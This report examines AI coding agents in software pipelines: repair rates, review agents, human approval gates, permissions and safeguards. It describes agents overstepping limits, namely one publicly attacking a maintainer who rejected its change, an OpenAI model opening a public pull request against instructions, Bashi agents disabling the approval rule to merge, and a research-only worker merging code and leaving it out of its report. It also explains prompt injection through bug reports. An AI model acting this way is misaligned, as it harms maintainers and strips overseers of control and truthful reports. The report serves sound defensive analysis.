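*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged changes for 30 days to see whether somebody had to repair them. It looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and changed at least one of the same files. A later fix to the same file may be unrelated to the earlier change, so two people judged whether each fix in a sample was a repair, and a model judged the rest. A person checked 60 of the repairs the model had confirmed and found that 54 were correct.

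Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Overall, agents' changes needed about 13 more repairs per 1,000 merges, a real but small difference.

Half of the repairs that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. When an agent's change was repaired, the same agent opened the repair 69.6% of the time, and a person did 27.4% of the time. Repairs were more likely when the original pull request had taken many commits to finish.

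The study probably undercounts faults in both groups, because it misses those that nobody noticed within 30 days and those that developers repaired without a separate pull request. It also doesn't show whether agents' code was worse or their users were quicker to repair it. A developer with an agent may fix a small fault that another developer would leave alone. The study also didn't match the two groups' tasks by difficulty.

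### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

Merged pull requests do not always deliver the improvement they claim. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes, each at three workload sizes and 12 times per version, and judged each fix at the largest size. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three made the code faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

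They also generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new code. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the software's behavior in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on input that the function was supposed to handle. One search routine could no longer find an entry if the entries had arrived in descending order. In a program that manages permissions, a failed check on one role could hide a permission that the role should have inherited.

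The tests in the pull requests would not have caught this. For 28 fixes, the pull request's own tests could run on the old code, and for 17 of those they passed. An ordinary test of behaviour should pass before and after a performance fix, but it can't show that the code got faster. Only two of the 30 fixes had a test that failed on the old code for a performance reason. In four cases, the pull request's own tests failed on the code that maintainers merged.

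Even when an agent adds a speed test, the test can be too lenient to be useful. One that Copilot added to a build tool allowed 100 milliseconds for a job the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

Codex changed 19 lines of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays sound, so that zooming would reuse an earlier calculation. The project's owner merged the change four minutes later. But the new code never stored the result of that calculation, so for ordinary audio it repeated the work each time.

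The 30 fixes aren't a random sample. Qi and colleagues chose ones that already changed a test and were easy to build and run, which favours small edits whose benefit can easily disappear. Comparing the 18 successes among the 30 merged fixes with the six among the 23 rejected ones also can't show that maintainers recognise good work, because the two groups went through different tests under different rules.

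Performance is easy to measure, but a maintainer would need many conversations to see any effect from a change to an assistant's prompt. A quick merge is therefore probably even weaker evidence that a change works when the change is to a prompt. A team that wants to know whether its repair loop works should retest a sample of merged fixes and count later repairs.

### The work left to maintainers

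Maintainers spend time reviewing even the proposals they reject. In Qi and colleagues' sample, they accepted fixes after a median of 1.2 hours and closed rejected ones after 24.3 hours. Most of the time before a rejection was waiting, but some rejections required real investigation.

For example, Copilot proposed a change to a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim that touched ten files and stored certain values for reuse. When a reviewer asked how much this would save in practice, Copilot conceded that the gain was much smaller than it had first described. The reviewer then asked the repository's owner whether there was any evidence that this part of the program was slow. By the time the pull request was closed, four hours after it opened, several people had spent time finding out that the problem might not exist.

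In another project, Copilot delayed loading some components until the first "INIT" command. According to the pull request description, the initial load time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that users would still have to wait, because every session begins with that command. Measuring the loading step alone could not have shown that the wait remained.

Maintainers often tell agents about the rest of the project when reviewing their pull requests. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the proposed change. In one, a reviewer told an agent writing documentation that users more often call a different function, which was already in the repository. Farrag's method misses many such references, so the real share is probably higher. These comments were more common in larger repositories, for both people's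 and agents' pull requests.

The burden also depends on the agent. Rahman and colleagues found an average of 1.31 human comments per Copilot pull request and 0.05 per Codex pull request. Codex's users have often already decided to merge, while Copilot's pull requests go to people who haven't yet been convinced. Copilot's average may also be higher partly because some projects that use it review everything carefully.

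### Three incidents of 2026

Merge and rejection figures don't capture what an agent does outside its pull request, which mattered more than the code in three incidents from 2026.

#### Matplotlib

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and volunteers do much of the work on it. In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance change. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

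The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh wrote that the agent had looked into his past contributions and speculated about his motives. The agent later posted an apology.

The rejected change did no harm to the code, which belonged to other people, but Shambaugh had to defend his reputation in public over a routine decision. Maintainers who expect such a reaction may become slower to close poor pull requests.

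#### Fedora

An agent also worked on other people's code in Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system that many volunteers help build. It was active in both the bug tracker and the installer, the program that puts Fedora on a computer.

The main burden of this kind of activity is the time it takes to check it. A confident but wrong comment on a bug report can lead the next developer to investigate the wrong cause. Mistakes in an installer are also awkward, because it runs before the user has a working system. Counting merged pull requests would leave out the time people spend on the comments.

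#### Pull request #287

An OpenAI model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it opened a public pull request, number 287, instead. The model's sandbox, an environment meant to limit what it could reach, didn't prevent this.

The model's instructions conflicted. A person given contradictory directions about where to publish something would ideally ask, or choose the option that is easier to undo. Posting to Slack is easier to undo than opening a public pull request, which anyone can see immediately, because a Slack message can be deleted before anyone outside the company sees it. An agent could do the same, but important restrictions shouldn't depend on how a model resolves conflicting instructions. Limits on the agent's network access and accounts can enforce them.

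Other people copied the result before anyone closed the pull request. Closing a pull request on GitHub stops the merge but leaves the proposed code visible, and even deleting it wouldn't remove the copies. OpenAI lost control over when and where its result became public, and this harm didn't depend on a merge. A check before merging can't prevent it because the code is already public by then.

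## Who reviews and approves an agent's change

When a faulty change can do harm only after it is merged, the last safeguard is usually an approval on the pull request. GitHub records an approval as an account, a commit, a verdict and a time. When people did all the work, reviewers could reasonably assume that the account's owner had decided to accept the change. Now an agent can submit the approval through that person's account, and the record looks the same.

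### Four acts behind one approval

Suppose Tom's coding agent opens a pull request that adds a date check to the refund tool. Tom's colleague Priya has to approve it. A review agent reads the change and sends her a list of findings. She looks at the list and decides to accept the change. Her own agent submits the approval through her account, and a script merges the pull request.

When an agent approves a pull request through a developer's GitHub account, GitHub shows the approval under the developer's name. The record doesn't show whether the developer read the change and approved it or the agent made the decision alone.

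| Act | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the change | Comments, if there are any | Who read it, and how closely |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | Account, commit and time | Whether a person or an agent used the account |
| Performing the merge | Account and time | Who or what ran the merge, and on whose instruction |

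Many companies require a second person to accept each change, so that nobody can alter the product alone. The rule is about the decision to accept, which is the one act GitHub doesn't record.

### The Bashi AI study

Manji (*Who Approved This?*, 2026) measured this gap at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead. The company builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data and controls changes to its systems. SOC 2 doesn't require a second reviewer, but Bashi chose to use approvals from a second account as its evidence.

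#### The team and its agents

The engineering team has three people: Manji and two engineers, who review pull requests and also write code with agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel, in four roles:

- An orchestrator kept track of the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges.
- A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals.
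- "Lane" sessions each handled one area, such as a feature or a data task.
- Workers were helpers that another session started for a single step.

All of these sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the rules protecting the repository. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

The merge gate required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of one check. Until 27 September 2026, administrators could merge without the approval and usually did. From 28 September, the team followed the rule but suspended it for some merges during an urgent security repair. From 3 October, the rule stayed in force on the main code.

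#### Matching transcripts to GitHub's records

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October. Manji compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of his agent sessions. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so his go back only to 14 September, two weeks before the team started working under the rule.

He searched about 2,200 session files for commands that approve or merge pull requests, including those inside scripts and loops. He then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, within ten minutes for a direct command and within four hours for a script that waits for tests. When he checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand, all the approvals and 14 of the merges were right.

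A match shows that an agent issued the command, but not whether Manji had told it to.

Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried an explicit marker of agent involvement. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from his account, bringing the total to 657 (84%). He could check 342 of the unmarked pull requests against transcripts, which showed that an agent session had opened 330 of them.

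#### Whose approval counted

From 28 September to the cutoff, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted each approval. The account also made 317 merges. Manji traced 310 of them to agents' commands, scripts or automatic-merge settings, and found no command for the other seven.

The table shows the 263 merges into the main code from 3 October, leaving out automatic updates of outside packages.

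| Valid approval from | Pull request opened from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, marked as agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, unmarked | 14 |

The last two rows total 71 merges, or 27%. In 57 of them, one agent worked on the change and another agent submitted the only approval, but GitHub showed one person reviewing another person's work.

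In those 71 cases, either Manji made the decision and an agent passed it on, or he left the decision to an agent instructed to look for faults. He didn't record which cases were which, so nobody can work out the split. The other 192 merges don't prove that a person read the changes either, since one of the engineers also uses review agents and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

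By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to assume that he gave those approvals himself, and he plans to disclose how agents submitted them.

### A test for each merge

Manji also wrote a test that uses GitHub's records to check whether a merge had the evidence the gate requires:

1. Find the pull request's last commit before the merge. This is the final revision.
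2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, from an account other than the author's, submitted before the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and it doesn't count if anyone has dismissed it.
3. Find the latest run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. It must also have finished before the merge, and passed.

A merge needs both the approval and the check. Running the test on all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could easily schedule it.

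Suppose Tom's agent pushes commit A. The required check passes on A at 10:08, and Priya approves A at 10:20. At 10:24 the agent pushes commit B, which it describes as a tidy-up but which also changes the refund limit from 30 days to 31. The check on B starts at 10:25 and passes at 10:33. Priya approves B at 10:40.

| Time of merge | Approval of the final revision | Check on the final revision | Result |
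|---|---|---|---|
| 10:22 | Yes (A) | Passed | Pass |
| 10:30 | No, only of A | Still running | Fail |
| 10:35 | No, only of A | Passed | Fail |
| 10:41 | Yes (B) | Passed | Pass |

The merge at 10:35 is the easiest to miss because the pull request has an approval and a passing check, but nobody has approved the 31-day limit. If somebody reran the check on B at 10:38 and it failed, the merge at 10:41 would also fail the test, because only the latest run counts.

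GitHub can dismiss an approval automatically when a new commit arrives. At Bashi, this happened to 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, about a quarter of the pull requests merged from 28 September onward. For 29 of these approvals, the new commit only brought in the latest code from the main branch. Another 51 were dismissed after a rewrite of the branch's history, and 26 after new work. All but one of the 84 pull requests were approved again before they were merged.

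If Priya's agent had pushed commit B to Tom's pull request through her account, her approval of B would still pass the test, because it would come from an account other than Tom's. GitHub has an option to require approval from someone other than the last person who pushed, but Bashi hadn't turned it on. The test also doesn't show whether Priya or her agent made the decision at 10:40. All 263 of Bashi's merges passed the test, including the 71.

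### How merges escaped the gate

From 28 September, 24 merges failed the test, 18 of them before 3 October. Of those 18, 14 received an approval only after the merge and four never received one.

Most of them went through because an agent had turned off the approval rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Starting the next day, under a recorded emergency procedure, the merge script turned off enforcement before each merge and turned it back on afterwards.

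On 1 October, the script also wrongly treated four changes as having passed their tests and merged them, because it used each pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the last commit. That check had failed for three of the changes and hadn't started for the fourth. Enforcement was off, so the script was the only remaining safeguard. The team's change log recorded all four changes as passing.

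The six later failures happened outside the protected branches. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the pull request below it. On 14 October, an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds.

Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so the approvals on six of the seven were for an earlier revision. The checks on the new revisions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges and passed. The rules covered only the main code and production, so nothing blocked the merges.

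This broke no company rule. The combined change, with 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, needed a new approval and a new check before it could enter the main code, and it got both. But a single approval of all 56 files may involve a less careful review than eight approvals of smaller pieces.

Written instructions were an even weaker barrier. In August, a worker merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action. The worker's report didn't mention the merges, and Manji found out about them from a routine query.

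The study covers one company, one repository and three people, and the gate was fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers he surveyed, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the transcripts, so outsiders can't check his matching. The 27% is therefore weak evidence of how common such approvals are elsewhere. But the underlying problem can occur wherever agents use people's accounts.

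### What review agents do

A review agent reads a pull request and reports possible faults, usually with the affected lines and an estimate of each fault's severity. The simplest version gives a model only the diff, the list of changed lines. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried this and got vague suggestions and reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). It now runs up to seven specialised reviewers, including ones for security and performance. A coordinating agent removes duplicates, judges how serious the findings are and posts a single comment.

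*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex. They found that a model caught more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Whether a warning is correct often depends on code in another file. In an example from GitHub, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but a file outside the change already handled missing products.

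#### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Suppose a warning about a serious bug would save 120 minutes if correct. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A warning with a 50% chance of being correct saves 45 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance is still worth posting. A typo comment that saves 2 minutes isn't worth 10 minutes of checking, even if it is certainly right.

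OpenAI chose a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs but raises fewer false alarms, because developers stop using one that raises too many. A different balance might suit an automatic repair loop, since a coding agent can check a doubtful comment with little effort, though it may also mistakenly change correct code.

#### Defects caught and false comments

In 2025, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, especially since Codex often helps make the change. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Any estimate of how many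 comments are wrong is therefore rather uncertain.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports the newest figures, which come from GitHub's tests of its own reviewer, Copilot code review. GitHub sells three tiers of Copilot code review, each of which gives the same change to several reviewers.

| Tier | How it works | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
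|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three reviewers, and one more to check their findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight reviewers on three models, and one more to check and combine | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. Even Max missed about a third of the issues. Voting reduces the number of wrong or pointless comments, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer noticed. The comparison between tiers is imprecise because GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, while the experiments with the other two included outside projects.

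Reviewers find many more problems when a team tells them what to look for. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer found 98% of the required problems when it had the repository's written rules, and 58.3% without them. In one example, renaming a notification from "completed" to "done" looks harmless and compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name. The 98% applies only to violations of rules that somebody had already written down, so it doesn't measure how many unforeseen bugs the reviewer would find.

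#### Errors shared with the authoring model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code, as Codex, and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computation.

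This fits the worry that a model overlooks its own mistakes but doesn't prove it, because Codex's bugs may be harder to find. The test also included only bugs that people had already identified, so it couldn't reveal the kinds of bugs that both the model and people miss. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, based on how often its comments lead to changes.

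Using a second company's model helps a little. On GitHub's benchmark of 219 proposed changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3%. Adding the second model reduced the number of critical bugs missed by about an eighth. The changes came from open-source projects, so the result doesn't show how well either model reviews code it wrote itself.

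A person who only checks an agent's findings may miss the same faults the agent missed. For example, if the review agent never mentions the 31-day limit and Priya only checks its findings, she won't check the limit either.

### Agents that approve and agents that block

According to Manji, Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but leave approval to someone else. Other companies give their agents more authority. Cloudflare's system, for example, approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems.

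According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready, but this assessment doesn't count toward the approvals required to merge. Administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and can limit this to certain file paths. The option is off by default. A new commit dismisses Copilot's approval just as it would a person's.

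If a repository requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, no person needs to approve. Since August 2026, according to GitHub (2026), Copilot can also automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. A team that uses both features should make sure Copilot's approval is never the only one on code Copilot wrote. GitHub already has a related rule that someone who asks its coding agent for a change can't give a required approval for the result.

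A team that wants a person's approval on certain files can name people as "code owners" and require approval from one of them. An agent can still review those files, but its approval won't satisfy the rule, provided it has its own account.

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a brief summary of an article in The New Stack, reports that an agent at OpenAI reviews every engineer's pull request for security and can block a merge without a person's involvement. It also reports that OpenAI's review models reached "superhuman" results on benchmarks, but gives no figures.

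OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes a similar feature for customers, a security scan that runs in CI and can fail if it finds a problem above a severity the team chooses. If the repository makes that scan a required check, a failure blocks the merge. According to the same document, an engineer decides whether to apply a security fix.

Letting an agent block changes is less risky than letting it approve them, because a wrong block delays a good change until somebody overrules it, but a wrong approval can let a fault through with no one else looking. Blocking can still do harm if false alarms hold up an urgent repair or lead engineers to overrule the agent by habit. A clean security scan is not approval of the whole change, since the scan could correctly find no vulnerability in a refund tool that pays customers a day late.

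### Should a person have to approve?

Some teams have made human review of pull requests optional, as OpenAI did in the experiment where Codex wrote all the code. Codex reviewed its own work, asked other agents for reviews and revised the change until all of them approved it. Lopopolo's reason is that waiting takes more time than correcting mistakes.

Reviewers are under pressure. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) writes that engineers at his company, Mergify, opened 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026. He proposes merging routine updates automatically if they pass their tests, and reserving close review for changes that alter behaviour, affect shared interfaces or are hard to undo. Danjou has a commercial interest in this view because Mergify sells software that automates merges, but his argument makes sense.

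According to IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford studied a mid-size business where the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

There are also good arguments for keeping human approval mandatory. Review agents miss many faults, and may miss the same ones as the agent that wrote the code. Human approval also makes somebody responsible for the result. A draft of SLSA, a security standard for software supply chains, calls for two trusted people to agree on every change to a protected branch. Danjou wants less review overall, but says no AI reviewer will point out that a correct change is pointless because the company is about to drop the feature.

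#### What a mistake costs

Suppose a human review costs $30 of an engineer's time, 2% of changes contain a serious fault that the tests and review agents missed, and the reviewer catches half of these faults. Reviewing 100 changes costs $3,000 and catches one fault, so requiring review is worthwhile if such a fault costs more than $3,000 on average. If better automated checks cut the share of faulty changes to 0.5%, the cost per fault caught rises to $12,000.

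For an internal tool with a few hundred users, a fault may cause only an hour of annoyance and need a quick fix, so optional review may be better. A wrong refund limit could cost a shop far more than $3,000 over a weekend. The calculation doesn't account for delays. At Bashi, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours after the rule took effect, but so much else changed in those weeks that Manji doesn't attribute the increase to the rule.

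The cost of a mistake also depends on whether reverting the merge undoes the harm.

| Change | After reverting the merge | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | Nothing remains | Merge once the checks pass |
| Layout of an internal dashboard | Some lost time | Human review optional |
| A sentence in the support agent's prompt | Bad answers that may have gone unnoticed for weeks | A person reads test conversations from before and after |
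| The limit in the refund tool | The shop has already paid the refunds | A person approves |
| A script that deletes old customer records | The data is gone unless there is a backup | A person approves after a trial on a copy |

Lopopolo's argument works for the first two rows. It is weaker for the prompt, because a mistake is easy to correct only after somebody notices it. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful lasted 15 days, but human reviewers had missed it too, so requiring an approval would not have prevented it.

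#### When review mattered at Bashi

The two engineers' answers help explain why an approval sometimes adds so little. When asked whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, one answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The first engineer has review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the findings and decides whether to post them.

Both engineers said review mattered when they compared the change with something outside the diff. The first engineer ran a test that had passed in CI five more times, and it failed three times. At that failure rate, a single CI run would pass 40% of the time. The second engineer mentioned trying boundary values, such as day 30 in the refund example.

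Review added little when it repeated what CI had already shown, or when the second engineer "read the diff on its own, like a model would". Bashi's rule also required many repeat approvals after updates that left the change the same, and these took "close to zero effort".

These answers come from two people responding to their manager's questions, so they are only illustrations. They suggest that requiring an approval is less useful than requiring the reviewer to try something the author and CI haven't, and to write down what they tried.

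The first engineer also approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. A reviewer whose approval is conditional should request changes instead, because the gate doesn't check the text of an approval.

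## Which permissions each part of the pipeline needs

Some agents have been able to do more than their tasks required. At Bashi AI, an agent that was only supposed to do research merged two pull requests, and other agents switched off the approval rule. An OpenAI model put a result meant only for Slack in a public pull request.

Bashi corrected most mistakes by writing more instructions. Manji classified 45 standing corrections to agents. A technical barrier fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text, which works if a later agent receives and obeys the file. These counts are approximate because a model helped with the classification and nobody repeated it.

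### Five roles and seven rights

The table shows which permissions each part of the pipeline needs. It is this report's synthesis of GitHub's rules, OpenClaw's practice and Bashi's mistakes, not a published standard.

| Role | Read code | Write to a branch | Use live accounts | See secrets | Approve | Merge | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer | Documentation and changed lines | Scenario repository only | No | No | No | No | No |
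| Tester | No | No | Test accounts only | No | No | No | No |
| Fixer | Yes, except held-out scenarios | One branch per fix | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reviewer | Yes | No | No | No | No, but may comment and block | No | No |
| Merger | No | No | No | Its own token only | No | Yes, if the gate allows it | No |

The fixer and the reviewer need to read the code. The scenario writer uses the changed lines to decide what to test. It uses the documentation to decide what the correct outcome is, because an agent that infers this from the code may treat bugs as correct behavior. The tester acts as a customer, so it doesn't need the code. The merger needs only commit numbers, approvals and check results.

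Read access can also be too narrow. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, GitHub's coding agent can reach only the repository where it is working. This limits mistakes to that repository, but Anthropic's reviewer needed read access to all the relevant repositories to find the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. A reviewer could reasonably have read-only access to several repositories.

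The fixer can write only to a separate branch for each fix, so a bad edit can't reach the main code or another agent's work. The tester and reviewer shouldn't be able to edit the code, because a tester might fix a bug instead of reporting it, and a reviewer that edited the change would be reviewing its own work.

Only the tester uses live accounts, and it uses only accounts that exist for testing. If the fixer needs to see a bug on a real messaging service, it can ask the tester for another run. This takes longer, but it prevents the fixer, which can run any shell command, from controlling a live account.

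No agent needs to see a password or access token, because a separate program can log in on the tester's behalf, as OpenClaw's does on Telegram. An agent that can see a password or token may accidentally copy it into a log or pull request.

People still give approval wherever a rule requires human judgment. The merger should be a short script, not a language model, because comparing commit numbers and check results takes no judgment, and a script won't follow instructions written in a bug report. But Bashi's merge script misread the test results, so the repository should also enforce the merge conditions.

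None of the five roles can change settings, because an agent that can turn off the merge rule effectively has every permission the rule withholds. GitHub also warns that a single misconfigured company-wide policy or shared agent definition can cause problems in more than one place.

### Text from strangers

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can't always distinguish the two. If a stranger's bug report contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem called prompt injection.

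The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. If it can only sort bug reports, a stranger can make it apply a wrong label. If it can also merge, anyone who can file a report can influence what enters the main code. If it can see secrets and post in public, it could publish them. An agent that reads text from strangers therefore shouldn't also have permission to publish or merge.

The fixer is the hardest agent to restrict, because it has to read the report and write code. Having another agent summarize the report offers limited protection, since the summary may repeat an instruction that a stranger put there. A scenario with fixed fields leaves less room for such an instruction, and a person can check the fields quickly. The fixer may still go wrong, so its work needs an independent check before the merge.

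Only people with write access to a repository can start GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes text that a person reading the issue wouldn't see, such as HTML comments. But a developer can assign Copilot an issue written by someone without write access, and the filter doesn't remove visible instructions, so the developer should read the whole issue first.

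### The safeguards and the failures they prevent

#### A separate account for every agent

If each agent has its own account, the record shows which agent opened, reviewed or merged a change. At Bashi, agents shared people's accounts, and for 71 of the merges nobody could later work out who had decided to accept them.

Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and each links to a log of the session. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains that a signature also shows that the commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show whether the code is correct. Before April 2026, the agent couldn't sign its commits, so repositories that required signatures couldn't use it.

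Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. So without a code-owner rule, two agents with separate accounts could approve each other's work.

#### Short-lived credentials

A token that expires soon is of little use to someone who finds it in an old log, but expiry doesn't limit what the agent can do while the token is valid. One of Bashi's agents merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, so even a token that lasts an hour needs narrow permissions.

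Long tasks need a way to renew their tokens. Codex sometimes worked for more than six hours on one task at OpenAI, and an hour-long token would expire well before then. A separate program could issue each new token and refuse if somebody had stopped the task.

#### One branch and a draft pull request

When a developer mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, Copilot can push only to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch for it. Copilot can't run Git commands directly, and it is subject to the repository's branch rules and required checks. These limits prevent an agent from overwriting the main code or another developer's branch.

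Copilot opens its pull requests as drafts and can't mark them as ready, approve them or merge them. According to GitHub's June 2026 documentation, a person must review and merge them. Draft status prevents an early merge, but anyone can read a draft in a public repository, so it wouldn't have kept OpenAI's result private.

GitHub also doesn't count the requester's own approval, so a developer can't get around the rule on second approvals by having Copilot write the code.

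#### Approval before the tests run

Automated tests run the code in the pull request, sometimes on a system that holds secrets or can write to the repository, so a faulty or malicious change can do harm before anyone merges it. By default, GitHub doesn't run CI workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

Administrators have been able to turn this requirement off since March 2026. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access or read the repository's secrets. It also tells reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially closely, because those files control what the tests may do.

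#### Protected tests and settings

A code-owner rule can also stop a fixer from weakening tests to make a bad fix pass. The rule should cover existing tests, the judge model's instructions, workflow files, permission files and the file that lists the owners.

GitHub's ownership rules apply to whole files, so they apply equally to adding an assertion and deleting one in the same file. A simple solution is to let the fixer put new regression tests in a separate folder. A person who accepts a test can then move it to the protected folder.

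#### Limits on open requests

If a scenario wrongly expects a refund on day 31, and an hourly loop opens a new pull request each time the scenario fails, the maintainers will have 24 pull requests within a day for a fault that doesn't exist. Allowing only one open request per fault would prevent the duplicates, and limiting the total number of requests would stop a loop that keeps reporting new, nonexistent faults.

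According to OpenClaw, its automatic triage program, Barnacle, may label, comment on or close pull requests when an author has more than 20 open. Barnacle follows fixed rules and never runs contributors' code. If each agent has its own account, the limit should cover all the accounts that one person or company runs, because otherwise adding another agent would raise it.

#### Rollback

If a bad change gets past every check, rollback restores the last version that worked. For agent software, that version includes the code, the prompt, the tool definitions and, if the provider still offers it, the model. Restoring only the code could pair an old tool with a new prompt that describes it wrongly.

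If an agent repairs its own repository, the team must be able to restore the old version without it, since a bad change may have broken the agent. A person should practise this before the agent gets permission to open pull requests.

### Agents that start by themselves

GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes tasks that Copilot runs on a schedule or after an event. In one example, which comes close to a full repair loop, Copilot looks for failing tests on the main code each night, tries to fix them and opens a draft pull request. According to GitHub (2026), a comment containing a chosen phrase can also start an automation since August 2026.

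The person who sets up an automation chooses its tools. An automation that labels issues doesn't need a tool for pushing code, so it shouldn't get one. By default, automations ignore events from people without write access, although the owner can change this. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, who then can't approve them.

A pull request opened by one automation can start another. This chain pauses before CI runs the new code, because a person must first approve the workflow run.

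Anyone with write access can create an automation. Other people, including the repository's administrators, can't see the automation itself, but they can see the sessions it starts and the prompt those sessions used. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so changes to the prompt don't go through pull request review, and reverting a commit doesn't restore the old prompt. A team that relies on an automation should probably keep a copy of its prompt and tool list in the repository.

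### ClawSweeper

ClawSweeper, OpenClaw's maintenance bot, reviews issues and pull requests and closes some of them. For part of 2026 it could also repair and merge pull requests. Its code is in the public GitHub repository openclaw/clawsweeper, which dates from 23 April 2026 according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

#### Separate switches

OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper*, a guide for agents that operate the bot, describes the bot's permissions in September 2026. The maintainers controlled them with separate switches, and those that allowed writing and merging were off by default.

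| Switch | What it allowed when on |
|---|---|
| Execute | Scripts could make changes on GitHub |
| Fix pull requests | The bot could repair a branch or open a replacement pull request |
| Merge | Scripts that can merge could do so |
| Automerge | A maintainer's comment could start a review, repair and merge loop |

When someone commented "@clawsweeper automerge" on a pull request, ClawSweeper checked that the person was a maintainer and reviewed the latest commit. It could repair the pull request up to ten times, but only once per commit. It merged the pull request only if its review had passed the exact commit being merged, the checks were green, both merge switches were on, and nobody had marked the pull request as a draft or as needing human review.

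When the merge switches were off, ClawSweeper labelled the pull request "merge-ready" and left the merge to a person. A team could run the bot this way and compare its labels with the maintainers' decisions before letting it merge anything.

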